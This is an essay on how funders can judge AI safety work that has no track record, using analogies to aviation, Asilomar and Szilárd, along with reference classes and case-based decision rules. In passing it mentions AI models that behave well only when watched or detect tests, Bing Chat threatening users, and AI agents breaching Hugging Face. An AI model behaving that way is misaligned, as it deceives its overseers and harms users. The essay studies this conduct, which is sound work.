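# Judging the impact of safety work without a track record: analogies to other fields as evidence

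## Why safety work in a young field has no track record

Safety work is research, policy, standards or field-building meant to make harm less likely or less severe. In an old field such as aviation, funders can look up how earlier efforts turned out. In a young field, the harms they worry about have not happened yet, so they often draw analogies to other fields, such as nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or medicine. Much of the present debate concerns AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm.

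Suppose a funder has money for one of two AI safety projects. One team wants to build a test to detect AI models that behave well only when watched. The other wants to draft a standard under which companies would report AI accidents to a regulator. Each team believes its work would make a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe happens, the funder still won't know whether the chosen project helped, because there might not have been one anyway. Nor can the funder look up how often such tests or standards have averted an AI catastrophe, because they have no track record, meaning a set of similar past attempts with known outcomes.

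### Impact as a difference between two probabilities

The impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For a catastrophe that either occurs or does not, this becomes

impact = P(harm without the work) − P(harm with the work).

When work makes a harm smaller rather than less likely, its impact is the reduction in expected damage. The scenario without the work includes what other people would have done instead. If another donor would have paid for the same test a few months later, the catastrophe would be nearly as unlikely without the grant, so the grant has little impact however good the test is.

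Suppose a safety test, if it works, would lower the chance of a catastrophe over the next twenty years from 5% to 4%. That one percentage point matters a great deal if the catastrophe is large enough. A funder pays for the test, and no catastrophe happens in those twenty years. This outcome had a 96% chance if the test works and a 95% chance if it does nothing. By Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence), a funder who began 50% confident that the test works should now be 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.95), or 50.3%, confident. Even a catastrophe would have been weak evidence, lowering the funder's confidence only to 44%.

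Nobody can observe the 5% or the 4%. Once the project runs, there is no way to see what would have happened without it, and what does happen is a yes or a no, not a probability. Telling a 5% rate from a 4% rate with the reliability that medical researchers commonly ask of a trial would take roughly 6,700 worlds with the test and as many without it.

### Four reasons for the missing record

The most obvious reason is that the harm safety work is meant to prevent lies in the future. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, covers systems that match or beat the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A safeguard that works on today's models has not yet been tested on the systems it is meant for. Smaller failures have begun, including the July 2026 breach of the AI repository Hugging Face by AI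 agents, which the Hindustan Times describes in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. If the delay were the only obstacle, it would be enough to wait for results, as people who fund a flu vaccine do for a year or so to find out whether it worked.

But the harm is also rare. Shah and colleagues define a "severe harm" as an incident that significantly harms humanity, and they exclude anything that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash. A short run without accidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Yet if every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have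 been a 39% chance of nine successful launches in a row. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 years without an incident. Researchers usually deal with rare events by pooling many cases, and in a young field those cases have to come from other fields.

Some harms can happen only once. A catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity leaves nobody to revise the estimate of its risk, and a lesser one may change the world so much that the next attempt is no longer comparable. Trial and error can't work for such harms. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rely on theoretical analysis because a test could have caused the harm they feared.

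Finally, successful prevention is hard to distinguish from a false alarm, because in both cases nothing bad happens. This is why people can still dispute whether the computer repairs before the year 2000 averted anything. For the same reason, if twenty calm years follow a useless project, people can credit the project for them. Telling effective work from useless work would require a comparison group that faced the same danger without taking the precaution, and no such group exists for a danger to the whole world.

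### The evidence dilemma

These obstacles make it hard to know when to act. Engineers normally make a new technology safe by releasing it in stages, watching for problems and tightening the rules where they occur. Shah and colleagues call this "observe and mitigate" and think it is right for most risks, because premature rules can backfire. They point to airlines, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. The method fails for severe harm, because by the time anyone observes the harm, it is too late to mitigate it. People must therefore prepare mitigations before there is clear evidence of the AI capabilities that would require them.

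This is called the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a research survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do nothing or do damage, and those who wait may leave society exposed. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

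Besides the uncertainty about the danger itself, Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on whether existing precautions reduce risk in practice, partly because so few incidents are reported or monitored. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, but there is little proof that such plans work. This is a harder problem for the funder choosing between two proposals than uncertainty about the danger, because even someone certain that a catastrophe was coming would not know which project makes it less likely.

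Shah and colleagues offer a partial solution by sorting the risks. They prepare now for dangerous capabilities when they can foresee how those would arise, and postpone work on more speculative dangers, including those of a vastly superhuman intelligence, until there is more evidence. They admit that research done this early may produce mitigations that later prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. The sorting depends on their stated assumption that AI capabilities will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that assumption is wrong, a postponed danger could arrive before there is evidence about it or a safeguard against it.

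### The case for waiting, and a reply

Others conclude that policy should wait until the evidence exists. Casper and colleagues, who oppose this view, quote several people who hold some form of it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, hold that putting a probability on catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate it against. The investor Martin Casado would keep existing regulation until someone has established how much risk AI adds compared with ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors make the narrower demand that evidence meet a high standard when a policy is "highly committal".

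This makes a good deal of sense, because a rule written in ignorance may aim at the wrong thing and then be hard to repeal. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to the 5% and the 4% in the example above, which are invented. A real funder's figures would be better informed, but they would still be guesses.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence now available is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions behind it. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and they have no data on unprecedented harms. Waiting for more evidence may therefore not reveal the worst dangers.

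Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what may go into food. Process regulation limits how developers do it, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registration of large models, outside risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen such measures and respond to concerns about the burden by noting that large developers have already promised to do several of the most demanding ones.

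This narrows the disagreement considerably, because one can agree with Bommasani on bans and with Casper on reporting duties without contradiction. The historical part of the reply is weaker. Casper and colleagues recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, but they picked cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair count would include warnings about dangers that never materialized. Process rules would not fill the whole gap either, since incident reports show only what has gone wrong so far, and estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe would still require judgement.

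A funder can also act on weaker evidence than a legislator needs, because a grant that achieves nothing wastes only the money granted, while a bad law binds everyone. The funder still has to choose between the two projects.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

In an analogy, we reason from a known case, the source, to an unknown case, the target. When Casper and colleagues reason from tobacco to AI, tobacco is the source and AI is the target. A person who guesses how long a new kitchen will take from how long the neighbour's took is reasoning the same way.

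One neighbour's experience is weak evidence. A householder could instead look at twenty kitchens that local builders fitted in similar houses. These would form a reference class, the group of past cases treated as comparable to the target. If fourteen of them ran late, the base rate of lateness, the share of the class with that outcome, is 70%. A forecast that starts from this figure takes the outside view. An inside-view forecast starts from the details of the case itself, such as this builder's schedule, these cupboards and the delivery date for the sink. The base rate depends on which cases are included in the class. It might be 90% for kitchens in old houses, and the householder cannot work out from the percentages alone which class is the right one.

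Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. She could achieve this by forecasting the local average every day, which would be honest but would do little to help people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

A forecaster can also improve their Brier score by telling wet days from dry ones. The score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

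For rare events, the score barely distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. If a disaster strikes in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always gives the correct 1% will average 0.0099, and one who always says disaster is impossible will average 0.0100. It would take a very long series of forecasts to tell them apart, even though believing the second forecaster is dangerous.

### What people consult instead

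Bengio and colleagues report that knowledge about AI dangers that have yet to arise rests on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. People who must decide about safety work also draw on other fields. Philosophers have theories of when an analogy supports its conclusion, and historians have cases in which people acted before a harm arrived. Older fields have measured what some of their precautions achieved, though for other dangers. Writers on AI compare it directly with earlier technologies. Psychologists have tested whether people forecast better when they reason from similar cases, and some past forecasts are now old enough to score. AI safety has some early results of its own. Nearly all are proxy outcomes, which are early, measurable results, such as how often a model gives dangerous answers in tests, used in place of observing a catastrophe.

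## What an argument from analogy can support

The funder's second option was a standard under which companies would report AI accidents to a regulator. Its supporters will probably point to aviation, where crews and controllers report near misses as well as crashes, so that others can correct a fault before it kills anyone. Even if these reports have made flying safer, a conclusion about AI needs two further premises, and people usually leave out the harder one.

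### The argument in full

Let W be a kind of safety work, A the field in which it worked, and R the respects in which that field resembles AI. The argument runs:

1. W reduced harm in A. (Incident reporting made flying safer.)
2. A resembles AI in respects R. (In both fields, small failures are far more common than disasters, and many operators use the same few designs.)
3. R is what made W effective in A. (Reporting worked in aviation because there were many small failures to learn from, and because a lesson from one aircraft applied to every other aircraft of that design.)
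4. Therefore, W will probably reduce harm from AI. (Incident reporting will probably make AI safer.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual textbook form of an argument from analogy. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature or a similar one. This form includes everything above except premise 3. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton quotes a 1936 logic textbook by George Joyce that gives almost the same form. Joyce then added premise 3 as a separate condition, saying that the inference is fallacious unless the resemblance and the further feature are causally connected.

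Without this premise, R could be an irrelevant similarity, such as that aviation and AI both employ many engineers and need expensive equipment. Premises 1 and 2 would still be true, but they would give no reason to expect reporting to work for AI. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a more extreme example. Being the same colour, among swans, obeys the same logical rules as being congruent, among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

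A longer list of similarities does not solve the problem, because the proportion of properties that two things share depends on how one divides the world into properties, and the known properties are not a random sample. A supporter of the reporting standard will list what AI has in common with aviation, and an opponent will list the differences. The same objections apply to John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they will agree in another.

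Long lists of similarities have sometimes led people to correct conclusions. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. He was right, but he had ended his list by calling for an experiment to test the prediction.

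The three premises together do not guarantee the conclusion, because reporting may also have depended on something that aviation has and AI lacks, such as a regulator that can ground a fleet. A general law that reporting reduces harm wherever R is present would guarantee the conclusion, but it would also make the analogy to aviation unnecessary, because the law would apply to AI directly.

An analogy can also support a conclusion when we know which factors determine an outcome but not how they determine it. If year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine the price of a used car, we can infer one car's price from that of another that matches it on all six. Nobody has such a list of factors for the impact of safety work.

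### Similarities across fields and causes within them

In his *Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes divided the comparison between two cases into the known similarities (the positive analogy), the known differences (the negative analogy), and the facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target (the neutral analogy). The conclusion of an argument from analogy belongs to the neutral analogy until someone establishes whether it holds for the target.

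The philosopher Mary Hesse put such comparisons into a table with one column for each case in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). For incident reporting it might look like this:

| Aviation | AI | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures are far more common than disasters | So far, the same | Positive |
| Many airlines fly the same few designs | Many companies build on the same few models | Positive |
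| Crews usually notice a near miss | Users may not notice that a model has failed | Negative |
| Near misses often share their causes with crashes | Unknown | Neutral |
| Reporting made flying safer | The question at issue | Neutral |

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal. These are the similarities and differences between the two fields. She called the relations down a column vertical. These connect facts within one field, and she required them to be causal. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about rows. Premise 3 is a claim about the aviation column, so only evidence about aviation can establish it.

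Hesse also rejected any analogy in which the target is known to lack an essential property of the source. Physicists once worked out how heat spreads by treating it as a fluid. The amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, but the amount of heat turned out not to, which on Hesse's view made the analogy unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her rules as too strict. Franklin's argument would fail the causal requirement, and which differences are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Users' failure to notice faults is a serious difference if the aim is to collect reports, but it hardly matters when comparing how airlines and AI companies buy insurance.

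The neutral row about causes is the most troubling for the reporting standard. In aviation, the kind of instrument misreading that causes a near miss can later cause a crash, so investigating the near miss may prevent the crash. If an AI catastrophe would have different causes from the everyday failures of chatbots, a regulator could collect thousands of reports without learning much about the catastrophe.

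In a young field, many of the important rows are neutral. Mill made a similar objection to an argument for life on other planets. In 1785 Thomas Reid had argued that the planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Mill replied in effect that people knew too little else about the planets for these similarities to count.

Adding more source industries, such as railways or chemical plants, supports the standard less than it seems to. In *Pure Induction*, a chapter of the same treatise, Keynes (1920) set two conditions under which further instances strengthen a generalisation. There must already be some reason, apart from the instances themselves, to think the generalisation could be true. And if it is false, the next instance must have a real chance of contradicting it. Another industry with the same kind of regulator and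 machinery barely meets the second condition, since reporting would probably work there whether or not it works in general. A success in a very different industry would be more informative.

### Two conditions for a plausible analogy

In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), the philosopher Paul Bartha defends two conditions from his earlier work. He also wrote the Stanford entry, which presents them favourably. One condition, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature one hopes to find in the target. Under this condition, premise 3 requires an explicit account of that connection.

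In aviation, a crew's report might prevent a crash as follows. The crew notices that an instrument misled them and reports it because they trust that they won't lose their jobs for doing so. An analyst finds the same complaint in other reports, and the regulator orders every airline with that aircraft to replace the instrument.

Bartha's other condition, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no known barrier to the same connection in the target. The aviation account may face barriers at each step when applied to AI. If a model behaves well only when watched, people may never see a failure to report. Companies may fear that their reports will help competitors or end up in court. Analysts may be unable to find the cause of a failure, because researchers often cannot explain why a model acted as it did. Any of these could prevent the connection from holding in AI, though a well-written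 standard could deal with some of them, for example by protecting the people who report.

Some differences make an argument from analogy stronger. Airlines have to repair aircraft one at a time, whereas a company that hosts its own AI model can replace it for all its users at once. Overall similarity is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the argument. For example, microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is better for ancient Mars because cold makes life harder.

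Bartha's second condition excludes only known barriers, so it is easiest to satisfy when people know very little, which is awkward in a young field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges a related worry, that the two conditions may be too vague or too permissive. This objection would defeat them if they were meant to show that a conclusion is probably true, but Bartha justifies them only as support for a weaker claim.

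### Plausible and probable

Bartha distinguishes two senses of "plausible". Calling a conclusion plausible may mean that it has some degree of probability, or that there is enough initial reason to take it seriously and investigate it, which philosophers call prima facie plausibility. The second sense doesn't assign the conclusion a probability, even a low one. For example, a detective can have good reason to question a suspect without being able to estimate how likely the suspect is to be guilty.

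Medicine has a good example. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing compounds as treatments for muscle spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The analogy was a reason to run the trials, but doctors' confidence in the drug came from the results.

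By this standard, the analogy with aviation can justify paying for a trial in which a few AI companies report incidents for a year and someone checks whether the reports reveal common causes. It can't support a claim that reporting would lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%. The conclusion of the numbered argument is therefore too strong, because the premises, as people usually defend them, support "may reduce harm" and not "will probably reduce harm".

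Bayes' rule does not easily turn an analogy into a higher probability, because updating requires new evidence, and a funder who hears the argument from aviation usually knows the facts about aviation already. Some philosophers reply that an analogy can instead show that an idea deserves a starting probability high enough for later evidence to matter. This seems right, though choosing that probability is still a matter of judgement.

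Radin Dardashti and colleagues go further, arguing that observing a laboratory system can sometimes confirm a theory about another system that nobody can study directly. Their example is a "dumb hole", a laboratory analogue of a black hole. Such an experiment at least produces new evidence, but critics reply that nobody knows whether the equations the two systems are supposed to share describe real black holes. An AI catastrophe can't be studied directly either, and no equations cover both it and a plane crash.

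### Norton's objection to general rules

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for general conditions at all. In an earlier paper, Norton compares two inferences with the same form. Chemists can melt a few samples of bismuth and infer a melting point for all bismuth, but they can't do the same for wax, because "wax" names a family of substances. Only facts about bismuth and wax explain why the first inference is more secure.

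In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that an analogy supports a conclusion only if some fact about the two cases warrants it. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. Mountain peaks on Earth light up in the same way before the plains around them, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. For Norton, the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in the same way in both places warrants this conclusion. The moon also has hollows that look like seas, but they contain no water. The moon resembled the Earth equally in both cases, but only the inference to mountains was supported by such a fact.

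Norton argues against Hesse and Bartha that each new condition leaves something to intuition, such as which causes are relevant, and so requires further conditions. He would have the funder find out whether small AI failures have the same causes as large ones, rather than make a general comparison between aviation and AI.

Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule of analogy and says he never meant to provide one. But he objects that people often use an analogy in the hope of discovering the fact Norton asks for. Some nineteenth-century physicists suggested that atoms give off light much as a tuning fork gives off sound, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, so on Norton's account they had no warrant for the idea. It turned out to be wrong, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to test.

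Bartha has the better case on what to investigate, because funders of AI safety work could hardly begin if they had to establish the connecting fact first. But Norton's demand is right for a legislator who wants to impose the reporting standard on the whole industry because it worked for airlines. The legislator should have evidence of the shared causes before doing so.

### One case, many reference classes

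Instead of arguing from aviation alone, the funder could count how often reporting schemes of all kinds have reduced harm. But the funder would then have to choose which schemes to count, just as the householder had to choose between comparing the new kitchen with all kitchens and comparing it only with those in old houses. In an invented example, 60% of all reporting schemes reduced harm, but the share was 30% among schemes in which companies report on themselves and 80% among those run by a regulator with the power to order repairs. A standard under which AI companies report on themselves to such a regulator belongs to all three classes, and the three figures do not determine the rate for schemes that combine self-reporting with a regulator of this kind.

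Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is easiest to see when probability is defined as a frequency, since a frequency has to be counted within some class. Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability either face their own versions of the problem or avoid it by giving up any explanation of why probability should guide decisions.

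One of the oldest replies comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well for life insurance, because insurers have records of many smokers of the same age and sex. For AI incident reporting, every added detail removes cases, and the most closely matching class is nearly empty. A statistician can instead choose the classification that best fits past cases, with a penalty for complexity, but this also requires a good number of past cases.

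Another reply is to treat the probability as a personal degree of belief, so that there is no correct reference class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) rejects this reply because people still need to know which objective facts should constrain their beliefs. A funder who simply feels 60% confident has still implicitly chosen a reference class.

Hájek's own answer is that probabilities are always conditional. There is one probability of success given that companies report on themselves and another given a strong regulator, but no unconditional probability of success. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the true one, though Hájek concedes that it does not settle which one a person should act on.

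*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single case. The tools therefore help an insurer with a million customers but not a funder judging one reporting standard.

Premise 3 would help here too, because if we knew what makes reporting effective, we would know which features should define the class. Without that knowledge, we can only give a range in the example, from 30% to 80%.

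### Choosing by weighted cases

Economists have a formal rule for choosing between actions on the basis of similar cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) score each action by adding up the results it had in past cases, after multiplying each result by the similarity of that case to the present problem:

score of an action = sum of (similarity × result) over the past cases in which someone took it.

The similarity weight expresses how much a case counts, here from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The decision maker takes the action with the highest score. The rule requires no probabilities, or even a list of possible outcomes, which makes it attractive in a field where nobody can supply either.

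Suppose that the funder remembers three cases. Reporting in aviation had a result of 10, and reporting in hospitals had a result of −2 because it cost more than it achieved. Crash tests for cars, the nearest match to the proposed test for AI models, had a result of 6. All these figures are invented, as are the weights:

| Past case | Result | Similarity to AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting in aviation | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
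| Reporting in hospitals | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Crash tests for cars | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Reporting scores 6.0 − 0.6 = 5.4 and testing scores 4.2, so the funder pays for the reporting standard. A colleague who gives aviation a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6, but agrees about everything else, gets 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4 for reporting and chooses the test. The two options tie at a weight of 0.48. The rule doesn't determine whether 0.4 or 0.6 is the right weight for aviation, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would settle it.

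The rule adds results rather than averaging them, so the number of cases people remember also affects the decision. If the colleague recalls that reporting had a result of 5 on the railways, and gives railways a weight of only 0.2, reporting gains 1.0 and wins again by 4.4 to 4.2. An advocate could therefore reverse the decision by mentioning one more industry, even a rather dissimilar one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) point out in *Case-Based Decision Theory* that the rule evaluates any two actions on entirely separate sets of cases. In the example, it evaluates reporting by what happened in aviation and testing by what happened with cars. If airlines were easier to make safe than cars, reporting would look better than testing even if it worked no better. A fair comparison would need a field in which people tried both.

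The original rule also gives any untried action a score of 0, so a new kind of safety work ranks below anything with even a slightly positive record elsewhere. The test for AI models avoids this only because the example treats it as the same action as a crash test. That is a generous assumption, because an AI model may detect the test and behave differently, which a car cannot do. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) extend the rule to allow for degrees of similarity between actions. This is more realistic, but the funder then has to guess a second set of numbers.

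Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Case-Based Optimization*, show that people who choose by past cases will eventually settle on the actions with the highest expected value, even after a poor start, provided that they suitably adjust their standard for a satisfactory result and face the same problem often enough. A shopkeeper who reorders stock every week has this kind of repetition. The result does not apply to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe that can happen only once, because they cannot face the same problem repeatedly.

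## Historical cases of acting before the harm arrived

A funder who reasons from past cases would want some that closely resemble AI safety work, ideally ones in which people foresaw a new danger many years ahead, worked on it while most experts were unconcerned, and clearly reduced it. Several researchers have looked for such cases and found few. The two most famous give weak support to the first premise of the argument from analogy, that the work reduced harm in its own field.

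### Cases that resemble the arrival of advanced AI

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled comparable events. MIRI promised beforehand to publish its whole email exchange with him. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises the first findings. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Sinick and MIRI listed six features that a case should share with its arrival, and went through all six for the financial crisis of 2008 and the eradication of smallpox:

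| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes a threat at an unpredictable time | Yes, though crises recur | No, the disease was millennia old |
| The world has little experience with it | New in degree, not in kind | Some countries had already eliminated the disease |
| Requires global coordination | Mainly national coordination | Yes, but of a different kind |
| Requires much careful work in advance | Not established | Mostly done before the campaign began |
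| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to act | Mainly their reputations | Savings on routine vaccination |
| Failure would be a global disaster | Smaller, but the closest in scale | About 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

MIRI set aside two other cases mainly because the expected damage was too small. Climate change would mostly harm poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less personal reason to prevent it, and MIRI expected it to do far less damage than AI. Geomagnetic storms, which can disable satellites and power grids, have expected losses of between $30 million and $30 billion a year. Even the higher figure comes to only $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

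This test is sensible for judging how hard politicians will try, because people try harder when they have more at stake. But it is less sensible for judging whether early technical work is useful, since engineers might learn as much from protecting a power grid as from protecting the world.

Sinick concluded that the 2008 financial crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully. Many powerful people failed to prevent the crisis even though it hurt them. Officials ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warning about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick thought overconfidence and the hope that someone else would act could do the same damage with AI. His account relied on a single book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions.

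The choice of case is also a problem. People remember the 2008 financial crisis because prevention failed. If regulators had quietly averted a crisis in another year, it would have no name, and nobody would have suggested it to Sinick.

### The features that make success look unlikely

MIRI's next studies were about people who prepare for a danger. Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had given several reasons why AI safety work looked unpromising to him. The danger was unlike earlier ones, few eminent scientists were worried about it, and the prediction behind the work was complicated. The work would be of little use if the danger never came, would get little feedback, and was starting fifteen years or more before anyone expected the danger to arrive.

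If successes with these features are rare, this may be because most attempts fail or because few people have tried. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of AI, points out that only a high failure rate would justify pessimism. Two successes would be encouraging if there had been four attempts, but not if there had been two hundred, so a search has to find the failures as well.

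### Asilomar and a danger that did not exist

The usual story of the 1975 Asilomar conference is that biologists noticed a danger in their own research, paused it and made it safe. Katja Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, checked this story against histories and her interviews with attendees.

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the result back into *E. coli*, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, told Berg that this was dangerous, and Berg put the experiment on hold. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the pause and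 recommended safety rules, which were stricter for riskier experiments and ruled out a few. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, made the rules a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, finds that the case has several of Berger's features. The danger was fairly new and hard to reason about, and learning from mistakes could have been disastrous. But eminent scientists led the effort, including three who later won Nobel Prizes, and Asilomar is a poor example of early action because they were concerned with experiments that were already possible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away.

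We also can't tell from Asilomar whether such rules reduce harm, because the dangers they were meant to prevent turned out to be close to non-existent. The pause may still have been reasonable, since even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a precaution. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time.

Grace therefore asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. She thinks the rules would have helped somewhat, though the weakened *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory proved hardier than expected. In her example, dangerous organisms escape about once a month and safety procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures halve the harm if each outbreak causes stomach aches, but if the first outbreak destroys civilisation, they only delay it by about a month. So a funder could measure a safeguard's effect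 on accidents precisely and still not know its impact.

Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their research if it had looked seriously dangerous. They wanted to keep outside regulators away, and they tended to think their own experiments were safe, though they agreed that other people's might not be.

The conference improved general laboratory safety at a time when many newcomers to the field had no training in handling microbes. But concern about engineered organisms probably drew some attention away from natural ones, which Baltimore thinks would still make better weapons. MIRI adds that the conference plausibly averted regulation, which was a benefit only if such research is better left unregulated.

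Asilomar is evidence that scientists can pause promising work because of a danger nobody has observed. But the field was small, and its members feared legislation. On the last night, a law professor frightened them with a talk on their legal liability. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, with more scientists and more commercial pressure. Anyone who cites Asilomar in favour of a pause in AI research needs to show that the earlier pause did not depend on conditions that AI lacks.

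### Leó Szilárd and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leó Szilárd fits Berger's list more closely. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, when few other physicists took the idea seriously. In the popular story, his foresight changed history. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, for example, traces the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, to a letter he persuaded Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in 1939.

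MIRI's *New report* summarizes Grace's study of Szilárd, which concluded that he was right that physicists could achieve a chain reaction, that a bomb based on it would have thousands of times the force of any then in use, and that such weapons might matter greatly in the conflict with Germany. MIRI notes that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions. The effects of his actions are much less clear.

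Szilárd offered the patent to the British War Office, which declined to keep it secret, and then to the Admiralty, which agreed in 1936. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, what this had achieved. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd wanted the British to fund his research, which they did not do. The patent assumed a reaction in which one neutron releases several more, and nobody knew of one until nuclear fission was discovered around the end of 1938. Szilárd had planned to begin his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein says the patent looks visionary only if one leaves out its many mistakes.

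A funder who backed Szilárd in 1934 would have been right about the danger but, at least at first, would have paid for experiments on the wrong elements.

After fission was discovered, Szilárd urged other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. American, British and Danish physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a measurement of how many neutrons fission releases. According to MIRI, this led several powers to start weapons programmes. MIRI judges that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German programme, on average across the ways events might have gone. But that programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so the delay may not have mattered. Even so, Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because it led physicists to start reviewing papers for security. Their system grew into the wartime secrecy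 regime, which its creators expected to be temporary.

The letter to Roosevelt led to a small committee that paid for experiments to find out whether a bomb was feasible. By 1941 the Americans had more or less decided that it would be too difficult. British scientists then concluded that the United States could build one fairly easily and sent a report, but the chairman of the American committee failed to share it. So an emissary from Britain had to persuade Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, who took over the research and pushed it towards production in 1942. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb arrived, but he concedes that this is speculative and that his interpretations are stronger than most historians'.

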